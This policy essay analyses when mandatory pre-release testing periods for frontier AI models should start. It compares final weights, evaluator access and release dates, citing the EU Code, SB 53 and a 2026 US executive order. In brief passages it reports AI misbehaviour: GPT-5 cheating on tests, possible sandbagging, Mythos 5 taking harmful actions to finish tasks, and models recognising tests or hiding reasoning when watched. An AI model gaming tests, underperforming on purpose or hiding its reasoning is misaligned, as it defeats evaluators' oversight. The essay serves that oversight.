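Suppose one candidate model finishes training on 24 April and another on 1 May. Engineers merge them on 12 May, and a separate team completes the filters on 20 May. Evaluators receive each version on the day it is ready, and the developer releases the product as soon as a 30-day testing period allows.

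| Meaning of "complete" | Period starts | Earliest release | Days with the released weights | Days with the weights and filters together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training step | 1 May | 31 May | 19 | 11 |
| Last change of any kind to the weights | 12 May | 11 June | 30 | 22 |
| Weights and safeguards both final | 20 May | 19 June | 38 | 30 |

The second definition suits a fingerprint, because merging produces a new one. But it still leaves evaluators only 22 days with the filters in place, and in practice the delay before the filters are ready could be much longer. Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. A 30-day period counted from final weights could expire before such classifiers are ready.

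The third definition solves this but makes the start date depend on software that developers adjust constantly, often to block a newly discovered trick. A compromise would be to start the main period at final weights and add a shorter one, perhaps ten days, starting when the safeguards are ready. In the example, the main period would end on 11 June and the shorter one on 30 May, so the addition would not delay the release. If the filters were not ready until 10 June, the earliest release would move to 20 June. The shorter period would leave time for the separate test of safeguards that Bowen and colleagues recommend.

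Developers may also declare a model complete, release it and later train it again. The new weights have a new fingerprint, so a strict rule would require another full testing period for every update, even one that only corrected a formatting error. In a policy paper, Anthropic recommends that developers publish a system card whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability. Applied to testing, that threshold would exempt minor corrections, but it would also exempt an update that weakened the model's refusals without adding a capability.

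### The cost of waiting and of making repairs

The delay caused by a testing period that starts at final weights depends on how long the developer would have waited to launch anyway. Tech Trenches, citing Amodei, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If the weights were final by the end of February, even a 90-day period would have ended on 29 May, without delaying the launch. The same period would delay a developer on a tighter schedule, like the one in the earlier example, by more than two months.

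Such a delay matters commercially. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because a few months often separate the leading American companies, and he puts their lead over Chinese developers at six to 12 months. A 90-day delay could therefore use up between a quarter and a half of that lead in released products. But companies can keep training the next model while evaluators test the current one, so a delay to release need not grow with each generation. The delays from a ban on using new models for research can accumulate, because each successor may take longer to build. Amodei intends that effect, but a legislator who only wants time for testing does not need it.

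Repairs are a more awkward problem because they can require more training. Suppose evaluators find on day 20 of a 30-day period that a model gives dangerous advice, and the developer needs five days of training to correct it. If the repair restarts the period, the earliest release moves from day 30 to day 55. If it does not, the developer can still release on day 30, but evaluators have only five days to test the corrected weights. In general, under a strict restart rule, a flaw found on day *d* that takes *r* days to repair delays release by *d* + *r* days, so the delay is longer when evaluators find the flaw later.

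The developer can avoid a restart by adding a filter, which leaves the weights and their fingerprint unchanged, or by arguing that the flaw is minor and releasing the model as it is. A filter may work for a narrow problem, such as questions about one pathogen, but it is poorly suited to a flaw like the tendency Anthropic found in Mythos 5 to take harmful actions to finish a task. That behaviour can arise in work that looks harmless from outside. For such flaws, a strict restart rule penalises the developer for retraining the model, which may be the safest response.

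## Starting the clock when evaluators have working access

If a testing period starts when training is complete, evaluators lose any days they spend waiting for access to the model. In the earlier example, the weights were final on 1 May and evaluators got access on 6 May, so a 30-day period that started on 1 May gave them 25 days to test. The wait can be longer, because a developer may first have to agree a contract, set up a secure connection and raise the evaluators' usage limits. If the period instead starts once evaluators can run their tests, the wait doesn't count as testing time.

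Starting the clock at access also gives developers a reason to grant it promptly, because each day of delay postpones the release by a day. If the developer in the example had given evaluators the final weights on 1 May, it could have released the model on 31 May instead of 5 June. Under the other rules, a developer gains nothing by giving evaluators access early, and it may prefer to leave them little time to find problems before launch.

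Past evaluations show that the length of a testing window can overstate how much testing was done. METR does not consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, partly because it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. That week included "at least 2–3 days" of attempts to make the model misbehave, according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen.

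### The 20-business-day provision

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for evaluators' work on "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Evaluators must have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as needed, and how much time is appropriate depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix also requires that they receive access, information, and enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

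The words "for example" make the 20 business days an illustration of a duty to allow appropriate time. A developer could therefore defend a shorter period for a familiar test, and an evaluator with a new method could ask for a longer one. The appendix also doesn't specify when the 20 days begin or provide for stopping the count if access fails. Evaluators can design some tests before they get the model and analyse results after they lose access, so a developer who gave only ten business days of access might argue that this other work made up the rest of the 20. If the count began with working access, all 20 days would come after the handover.

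Appendix 3.4 covers a developer's own evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same entitlements to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. There are two exceptions. First, a signatory needs no outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model must score no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must present no materially different route to harm. A model that clearly advances the frontier would fail the benchmark condition. Second, a signatory that searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any may proceed without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The lighter tests that signatories run at milestones during development do not have to meet the appendix's standards.

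artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that developers need not follow the voluntary Code and may show that they comply with the AI Act by other appropriate means. Its overview, written in July 2025, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can request information, demand access to models or order recalls. A company that gave evaluators ten days would therefore not automatically break the law, though it might have to explain why ten were enough.

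The same figure appears in AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to the sentence miclchen quotes from it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". That is narrower than the Code's "most systemic risks" and leaves room for shorter work on a modest update. Evaluators wrote AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) records that its staff contributed, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop it. Evaluators know how long the work takes, but they also benefit from having more time. Both documents come from a small field, so the shared figure may reflect one common judgement more than two separate estimates.

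### What more time allows

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools, which gives a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat runs that failed.

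With 20 business days or more, evaluators can do this slower work and repeat tests often enough to separate a real result from chance. They are then less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that the model does not have. The burden falls mainly on the developer, which has to keep staff supervising the evaluation for longer and may have to postpone a launch. The model may also change during that time.

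The comparison assumes that an evaluator's staffing stays the same regardless of the period's length, so a longer period means more hours of expert work. A bigger team could partly compensate for a shorter period, though ten people cannot always debug a test ten times faster than one. Charnock and colleagues drew on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, but nobody has given matched teams the same model for one week and for four. The claim that more time helps is therefore better supported than any specific cutoff at three weeks or 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues also write in places that the Code "requires" 20 business days, which is stronger than the Code's wording.

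Better access can partly replace time. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer samples to get a precise result. But a short testing period can also limit the value of better access, because evaluators with only a few days cannot read hundreds of pages of extra documentation.

### GPT-5 and other documented cases

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how the length of a single evaluation can be measured in different ways. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on Friday 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. The release came 28 calendar days after access, or 20 business days if the count starts on 11 July and includes launch day, but METR describes its evaluation as taking three weeks, or about 15 business days.

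GPT-5 would therefore have met a 20-business-day period starting at access, with no days to spare. It would have fallen one day short if the law required 20 complete business days between access and release, excluding both end dates, and about a week short if the law required 20 business days of actual testing. miclchen adds that public information does not establish whether METR kept its access until launch. OpenAI had three full working days between METR's preliminary results and the release, which is little time to act on a serious finding.

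Three weeks counts as short by Charnock and colleagues' division, but METR did more than look for obvious weaknesses. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating on tests. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Good access seems to have made those three weeks more productive than questions and answers alone would have.

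Other evaluators have had much less time. The table shows how a 20-business-day period would have affected five launches if it had started on the date given for one outside evaluator. The dates come from miclchen's collection, and the calculation ignores public holidays.

| Model | Evaluator | Access or testing began | Actual launch | Earliest launch under the rule | Delay in calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
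| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 20 October 2025 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

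These delays are upper estimates, because a developer facing such a rule would try to grant access sooner. Anthropic could have kept its launch date for Sonnet 4.5 by giving the UK institute a suitable version on 1 September, if one existed by then. Instead, the institute received an early snapshot a week before launch. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short window affecting what evaluators could conclude. The UK institute had three working days. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another the following Monday. Apollo has indicated that it had less than the full 12 days before launch for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Three more weeks might have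 made one possible, although the experiments might not have worked.

Short windows continued later in 2026. SecureBio tested its two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which was eight calendar days, six of them weekdays. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists later outside evaluations done in partnership with the developers, of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Many developers never disclose how long evaluators had, so the documented cases may not represent the whole industry.

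A short evaluation can be reasonable if the model resembles one that the evaluators already know. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, building on its earlier study of GPT-5. It judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement, with no changes in design or training incentives that were critical to the risks METR studied. A legislator could set 20 business days for substantially new models and perhaps ten for close successors, but would then need a rule for telling the two apart.

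### What counts as working access

Working access should mean that evaluators can run their planned tests on the right version of the model and at the necessary scale. Under a careless definition, a developer could provide access just by sending an evaluator a password. Evaluators mainly need a stable version, high enough usage limits, versions that don't refuse requests where a test requires them, documentation, and contact with the developer's staff.

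Evaluators need a stable version because a result applies to one particular configuration of software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) includes in that configuration the underlying model, its instructions and settings, the tools it can use and its safeguards. If the developer replaces the weights or changes a filter halfway through, evaluators cannot simply combine the results from before and after. A law could let the developer add newer versions but forbid it to withdraw the one under test. The version should also be close to the intended product. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to what customers will use, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards.

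Usage limits can reduce how much testing evaluators can fit into the period. Suppose they want a model to attempt 300 tasks ten times each, or 3,000 runs in total. This takes three days at 1,000 runs a day, but 30 days at 100 runs a day, which fills the whole period and leaves no time to correct a mistake. Evaluators and developers should therefore agree on a daily limit, based on the planned tests, before the period begins.

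For tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators often need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or at least one with its filters switched off. The Code's Appendix 3.4 mentions access to the version with the fewest safety measures. Such a version is also more dangerous if it gets out, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak or misuse it. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled connection.

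Documentation helps evaluators interpret test results. A model may fail a question because its standing instructions forbid an answer, and an evaluator who has not seen those instructions could wrongly conclude that the model does not know it. Past test results and a list of the tools available to the model help in the same way. Access to the model's written reasoning has become more important as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this ability undermines the assessments that the AI Act and California's SB 53 call for. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning shows one way to look for the problem, though a model may write down less of its reasoning if it infers that someone is reading it.

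Evaluators also need a person at the company who can answer questions and repair faults. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one employee to coordinate the evaluation, as companies in other industries do. Privacy can matter as much as speed, and the Code bars signatories from storing or analysing what outside evaluators send and receive during tests without the evaluators' permission. A group with a secret set of questions might reasonably refuse to begin until the developer has settled that point.

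"Evaluators" here has to mean outside evaluators. The developer's staff have working access to each checkpoint almost as soon as it exists, so a period that started with their access could end before any outsider saw the model.

### Stopping the count when access fails

Evaluators can lose working access after the testing period begins. Tolling, a term from the law of time limits, means pausing the count of days while a required condition is not met and resuming it afterwards. If A is the day working access begins, L the length of the period in days and P the number of days on which the count is paused, the earliest release date is A + L + P.

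In the earlier example, access began on 6 May and a 30-day period ended on 5 June. If the connection had failed from 12 to 15 May, tolling would have added four days and moved the earliest release to 9 June. Without tolling, the developer could still have released on 5 June, and evaluators would have had 26 days of access. Tolling also gives the developer a reason to repair the connection quickly.

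Partial failures need a separate rule. The law could stop the count on any day when the daily limit falls below the agreed number of runs for more than, say, four hours. The count would continue through brief faults but stop if a developer left the connection open and halved its capacity.

Losing access for one day can set evaluators back by more than a day. If a six-day test crashes on the fifth day and has to start again, adding one day to the testing period does not replace the five that evaluators lost. The essay *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a situation in which faults ruin three of ten planned trials and the team, under pressure because everyone else at the company is ready to launch, reports fewer trials instead of repeating them all. A law could let evaluators claim the time needed to repeat a test that the developer's equipment interrupted. It should not stop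 the clock for the evaluators' own mistakes, because a badly written test could then delay a product.

### Slow or understaffed evaluators

If the testing period starts when evaluators have access, the release date depends partly on people outside the company. Suppose the developer offers working access on 6 May, but the institute's two specialists are busy with a rival's model until 27 May. If the 30-day period starts when they begin work, the earliest release moves from 5 June to 26 June, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

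The law could instead start the period when the developer makes working access available, and give evaluators two business days to report anything missing. This protects the developer, but in the example, 21 of the 30 days would pass before anyone tested the model. A drafter cannot guarantee both that every counted day is available for testing and that an absent evaluator never delays a release.

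Evaluators are in short supply. Attendees at a discussion summarised by UK AISI noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time and must set priorities. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the EU AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. When drafting the chapter, they had assumed its rules would apply to between five and 15 companies. If 15 companies each released two covered models a year, evaluators would face 30 assessments. A team that spent 20 business days on each, one at a time, could complete about 13 a year, so evaluators would need three teams for every type of risk, before allowing for holidays or for several launches in the same month.

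The Code's exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator suggests a compromise. A developer could book evaluators well before the model is ready and turn to others on an approved list if they were unavailable. If no qualified evaluator could start within a set time, the testing period would begin anyway, with the developer's own staff testing the model, and the regulator would take the missing outside assessment into account. The regulator would also have to check the terms the developer offered evaluators, since a developer could otherwise make them so unattractive that every evaluator refused.

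The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to let developers choose when outside assessors are brought in and how deeply they test, based on what is most likely to yield useful results. This flexibility avoids wasting scarce specialists' time on an unsuitable checkpoint, but it also leaves the choice to the party with the strongest commercial reason to keep the work short.

A slow evaluator can do little to prolong a fixed testing period once it has begun, because the period ends on schedule whether or not the evaluators have finished. Under such a rule, Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6 would not have blocked the model. Evaluators could still try to pause the clock repeatedly by complaining about access. The law could limit this by capping the total pause, perhaps at ten business days unless a regulator agreed to more, or by requiring an official to settle disputes within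 a day or two. If several evaluators take part, the law also has to specify whose access starts the clock. Starting it when the first evaluator has access would let a developer admit one group early and the others in the final week, but waiting for the last would let any one evaluator delay the start for everyone.

The documented cases give more reason to worry about evaluators who accept too little access. Most of them had about a week for testing, and they often need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to say that its access isn't working, particularly if doing so would postpone a launch. SecureBio's policy is to report publicly when its access was insufficient and to disclose how long it had. A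 law that relied on evaluators to start and stop the clock would need to give all of them the right to make such disclosures and a way to report failures directly to the regulator.

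## Counting back from release, and what counts as release

A simpler rule would require a developer to give its model to evaluators at least 30 days before release, in whatever state the model was then. Release is the easiest of these events to date because companies publicize their launches. A regulator would compare the launch date with the date the model arrived, taken from its own records. It would not have to decide when training ended, which of several checkpoints was final, or whether mid-training belongs to base training.

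The rule also works in cases where some of the other start events fail. Each product built on a shared base model has its own launch date, as does a model made by merging two checkpoints or one that never stops learning. The developer can keep training the model and building filters throughout the testing period, so it loses little time if it plans ahead. In the earlier example, a 60-day period that began with the 10 April checkpoint would delay the launch from 20 May to 9 June. Starting it at final weights would delay the launch to 30 June.

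Counting back from release is equivalent in timing to starting the clock at access, because a 30-day gap between handover and release is the same length under either rule. The rules differ in what the developer must hand over. A strict access rule requires a version close to the product, while a rule that only counts back from release allows an unfinished one. Allowing an unfinished version delays launches less, but evaluators may learn less from testing it.

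### The US executive order of June 2026

The US government has adopted a voluntary arrangement that counts back from release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is classified and measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the order's wording, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone modify a biological virus would not be covered.

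Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under a final clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The period of up to 30 days therefore ends with a limited release to trusted partners, although CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and many other reports simply say "release". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that reports of a 30-day review before models reach the public are mistaken, or else use "public" in an unusual sense. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have a model before everyone else, so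 a model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely.

"Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum, whereas a minimum testing period would need the words "at least". A developer that gave the government two days would comply, and because participation is voluntary, a developer could also give none without breaking a rule.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The cut to 30 days lowered the maximum time the government could have under the framework but left the minimum at zero. Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thinks the cut was probably right for a voluntary scheme, since 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling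 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, warns that the review may be too short to identify risks.

The review could also lose some of its 30 days before it starts. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomes the order's rejection of licensing but notes that it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer asks on 20 April whether a model it plans to give to partners on 20 May is covered. If the NSA answers on 10 May, ten days remain. The developer then has to choose between a short review and a late launch, and the order has no rule for that choice.

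An outsider would struggle to check the NSA's decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the models first. It concedes that this would take longer, which matters because the whole review lasts 30 days at most.

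### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though it does not require anyone to publish the framework.

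Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access.

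That last provision goes further than the order's text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads it as possibly restricting a company's use of its own unreleased model, a use that many earlier proposals ignored. Such a restriction would partly address Adler's concern about developers relying on a powerful model before anyone outside has examined it. But it would apply only during the review, and staff could have used the model for months before that. It could also hinder the engineers who have to fix the problems reviewers find.

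Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early checkpoints. This addresses the main weakness of counting back from release, but it removes much of the benefit. In the earlier example, the weights were final on 1 May and the launch was due on 20 May, so the developer could share the final weights for at most 19 days without delaying the launch. To give the government 30 days with them, it would have to launch on 31 May at the earliest, the same date as if the period had started when training was complete. On a normal schedule, a developer can't provide a finished model for a full 30 days without delaying its release.

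The White House had still not published the framework in September, and CBS News reported no indication of when it would. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". He did not have to disclose how many days it took, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether reviews usually take 30 days or rarely reach that limit.

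A separate agreement has produced more public dates. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are for setting up controls and don't specify how many days evaluators get with any model.

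### Whether the order works as licensing

Dean Ball thinks the order's voluntary label is misleading. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in late June, he argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, citing two events from that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government asked it to. Altman said the company had planned to release it to everyone that day.

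Ball writes that one major problem with this system is that no company can find out what it must do to get a licence, because officials do not know either. He expected them to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. He also argues that delay is expensive, since a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, and that developers need many real users to improve their safeguards. Ball works at OpenAI, whose launch the government had just restricted, though he writes that the essay does not represent the company's views.

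He does not object to early access itself. According to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier had suggested that developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release. Officials would then have time to prepare for a new threat, but would not gain a new power to block the release.

Other readers of the order give more weight to the clause that disclaims licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the clause rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the benchmark would be a sound foundation for such a regulator if Congress ever wanted one. Just Security argues that the president could not have created compulsory licensing by order alone, because it requires a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt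 without one.

These replies address what the order authorises, but Ball's argument is about what companies feel able to refuse, and later events partly support it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. This came 12 days after the limited preview and more than three weeks before the framework was due, so Ball was wrong to expect refusals until a standard existed. But by waiting for the green light, OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission.

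The pressure came largely from powers outside the order. The government used export controls to take Fable away from the public, and it can use them again. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably do so against a company that did not cooperate. Repealing Section 3 would leave that threat in place.

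Unlike a licence, a fixed count of days gives a testing period a known end. OpenAI waited 12 days for general release, but nothing in the June arrangement would have prevented a wait of two days or 200. A statutory minimum of 30 days guarantees evaluators that time and lets the developer launch afterwards without anyone's permission.

### A date the developer can move

The order counts from the developer's planned release date, which can change. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 20 April for a partner release on 20 May, then postpones the release to 3 June to improve the model. The 30 days end on 20 May. Just Security notes that the order leaves open whether the government then loses access or negotiates an extension. If it loses access, the developer has two weeks to change the model when government evaluators can't test it.

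If the developer instead brings the launch forward to 6 May in response to a rival's announcement, the government will have had the model for only 16 days. The voluntary order contains no penalty for this. A binding rule would have to forbid release until 30 days after evaluators received the model, whatever launch date the developer had announced.

Counting back from the actual release date does not prevent a developer from submitting a poor version early. The developer could send evaluators a weak checkpoint in January so that the testing period had expired by the time it had a model worth selling. This would comply with the rule, but the evaluators would spend their 30 days on a model that no customer would ever use. The law could make a submission lapse after, say, 60 days, so that a January checkpoint could not support a May launch. It could also require the last ten days of testing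 to cover the final weights and safeguards. If the final weights were ready on 1 May and the filters by 10 May, this requirement would not delay a 20 May launch.

Both repairs require someone to decide whether the weights are final, which is part of what counting from release was supposed to avoid. A mistake in that decision matters less than it would under a rule that starts the whole period when the weights are final, because it affects ten days instead of 30.

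### Deployment in California, New York and the EU

Release is easy to date only when everyone agrees on which act counts as release. Existing laws use different terms for it and apply them to different acts.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving METR a checkpoint to evaluate is not deployment. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment either.

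New York's RAISE Act originally defined deployment more broadly. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a developer deployed a model by *using* it or by making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for development and evaluation. A developer whose lawyers used an unreleased model to review contracts would have deployed it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that largely modeled it on California's law, under which a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

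The EU's AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's preamble lists programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to do this. The preamble excludes purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. For example, an AI company that runs a model internally to screen loan applications for a bank could have placed it on the market, even though the bank's customers might never see the model.

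| Type of access | SB 53, "deploy" | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, "deploy" | EU AI Act, "placing on the market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff use it for ordinary work | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Outside evaluators test it | No | No | Generally no |
| Selected partners use it in their business | Yes | Yes | Yes, if supplied commercially in the EU |
| Customers use a preview or a programming interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, if supplied commercially in the EU |
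| Anyone can download the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if supplied commercially in the EU |

The laws agree most about use by customers and least about internal use. SB 53 regulates internal use without treating it as release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and must review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

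None of the three laws sets a minimum testing period. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, so a developer could finish testing, publish the report and deploy the model on the same day. The RAISE Act as first passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it set no minimum time for assessing that risk. A legislator could add a testing period to any of these definitions of release, and the definition chosen would determine when testing had to start.

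OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026, and the government cleared it for general release on 8 July. Under a 30-day rule, testing would have had to begin by 27 May if partner access counted as release, but by 8 June if only a general launch on 8 July counted. In the second case, partners could have used the model for the last 12 days of the testing period.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

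Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because its limited release was not a brief step before a public launch. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had made a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June the company launched Fable 5, a different model of the same class, to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

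A testing period that applied only to general release would have covered Fable 5, but not the Preview unless Anthropic later opened it to everyone. The organisations in the programme could therefore have used one of the most capable hacking tools with no minimum testing period.

Under SB 53's definition, Anthropic deployed the Preview in April if the model's training passed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The partners were testing their own software with the model, so the exception for evaluating the model itself would not apply. A 30-day testing period before deployment would have had to begin in March. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the relevant date would have been earlier, on the day Anthropic's staff first used the model for ordinary work. The EU date would depend on where the partners were. If Anthropic had supplied the model only to American organisations for use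 in the United States, it would not have placed the model on the EU market in April.

The 2026 executive order came later, but its wording fits this case better than a rule about public launches does. Its 30-day window counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, who are expected to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The window would apply to a similar release today if Anthropic took part and the NSA designated the model.

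There is a respectable argument for letting partners in sooner. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, each week the hospital waits leaves those flaws open to attackers who may soon have a similar tool. A 30-day wait before any partner used the Preview would have delayed such repairs. A limited release also gives the developer fewer users to watch and a realistic chance of withdrawing the model if something goes wrong.

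A law could reflect this by requiring a shorter testing period before limited release, perhaps ten days, and the full 30 before general release. It would then have to stop developers from selling to the whole market and calling it a preview. The number of customers is a crude test, since one large cloud company could pass the model on to thousands of others. A better definition of limited release would require the developer to name each recipient, forbid resale, and be able to cut off access on the same day. The developer would have to complete the full 30 days before dropping any of these conditions.

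Limited releases are harder to date from outside than public ones. A company announces a general launch, but it can give a partner access under a private contract. If the law counts back from a partner's first use, there will be no public date to count from unless developers have to report when that use begins. OpenAI shared the list of GPT-5.6's first partners with the government, so a duty to report both names and dates would add little work.

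Models with downloadable weights need the longest testing period, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release. The export controls of June 2026 removed Fable from public access after launch, which was possible because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. The same order would have done little about copies already on other people's machines. Yet the White House framework reportedly excludes open models. Nolan reports that some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The exclusion also leaves the government with no agreed period for examining the releases it would be least able to reverse.

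### Proposals for approval before release

Two proposals in Congress would involve the government before release in other ways. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

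Under an approval law, release depends on an agency's decision instead of a date. The agency could approve one model after three days and leave another waiting for a year. To protect both sides, the law needs a minimum review period, so that officials can't approve a model before evaluators have finished, and a maximum, so that they can't block it by never answering. The maximum would need its own start event, most naturally the day the developer submits a complete application.

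Evaluators who work inside a company could examine checkpoints during training instead of waiting for a handover. They could see how a flaw developed and learn early about a change of launch date. But a testing period that started when they gained access could expire before training ended. A law that relied on such evaluators would need to count the period back from release or forward from the date the weights were final.

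## Requiring passed tests instead of a fixed number of days

A fixed testing period gives evaluators time, but once it ends the developer may release the model regardless of what they found. In the earlier example, evaluators got access on 6 May and a 30-day period ended on 5 June. If they discovered on 4 June that the model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, the developer could still release it the next day. The developer could also let the 30 days pass with very little testing. A law that required the model to pass tests would prevent both outcomes. It would also need no start event, because the developer could release the model as soon as it passed.

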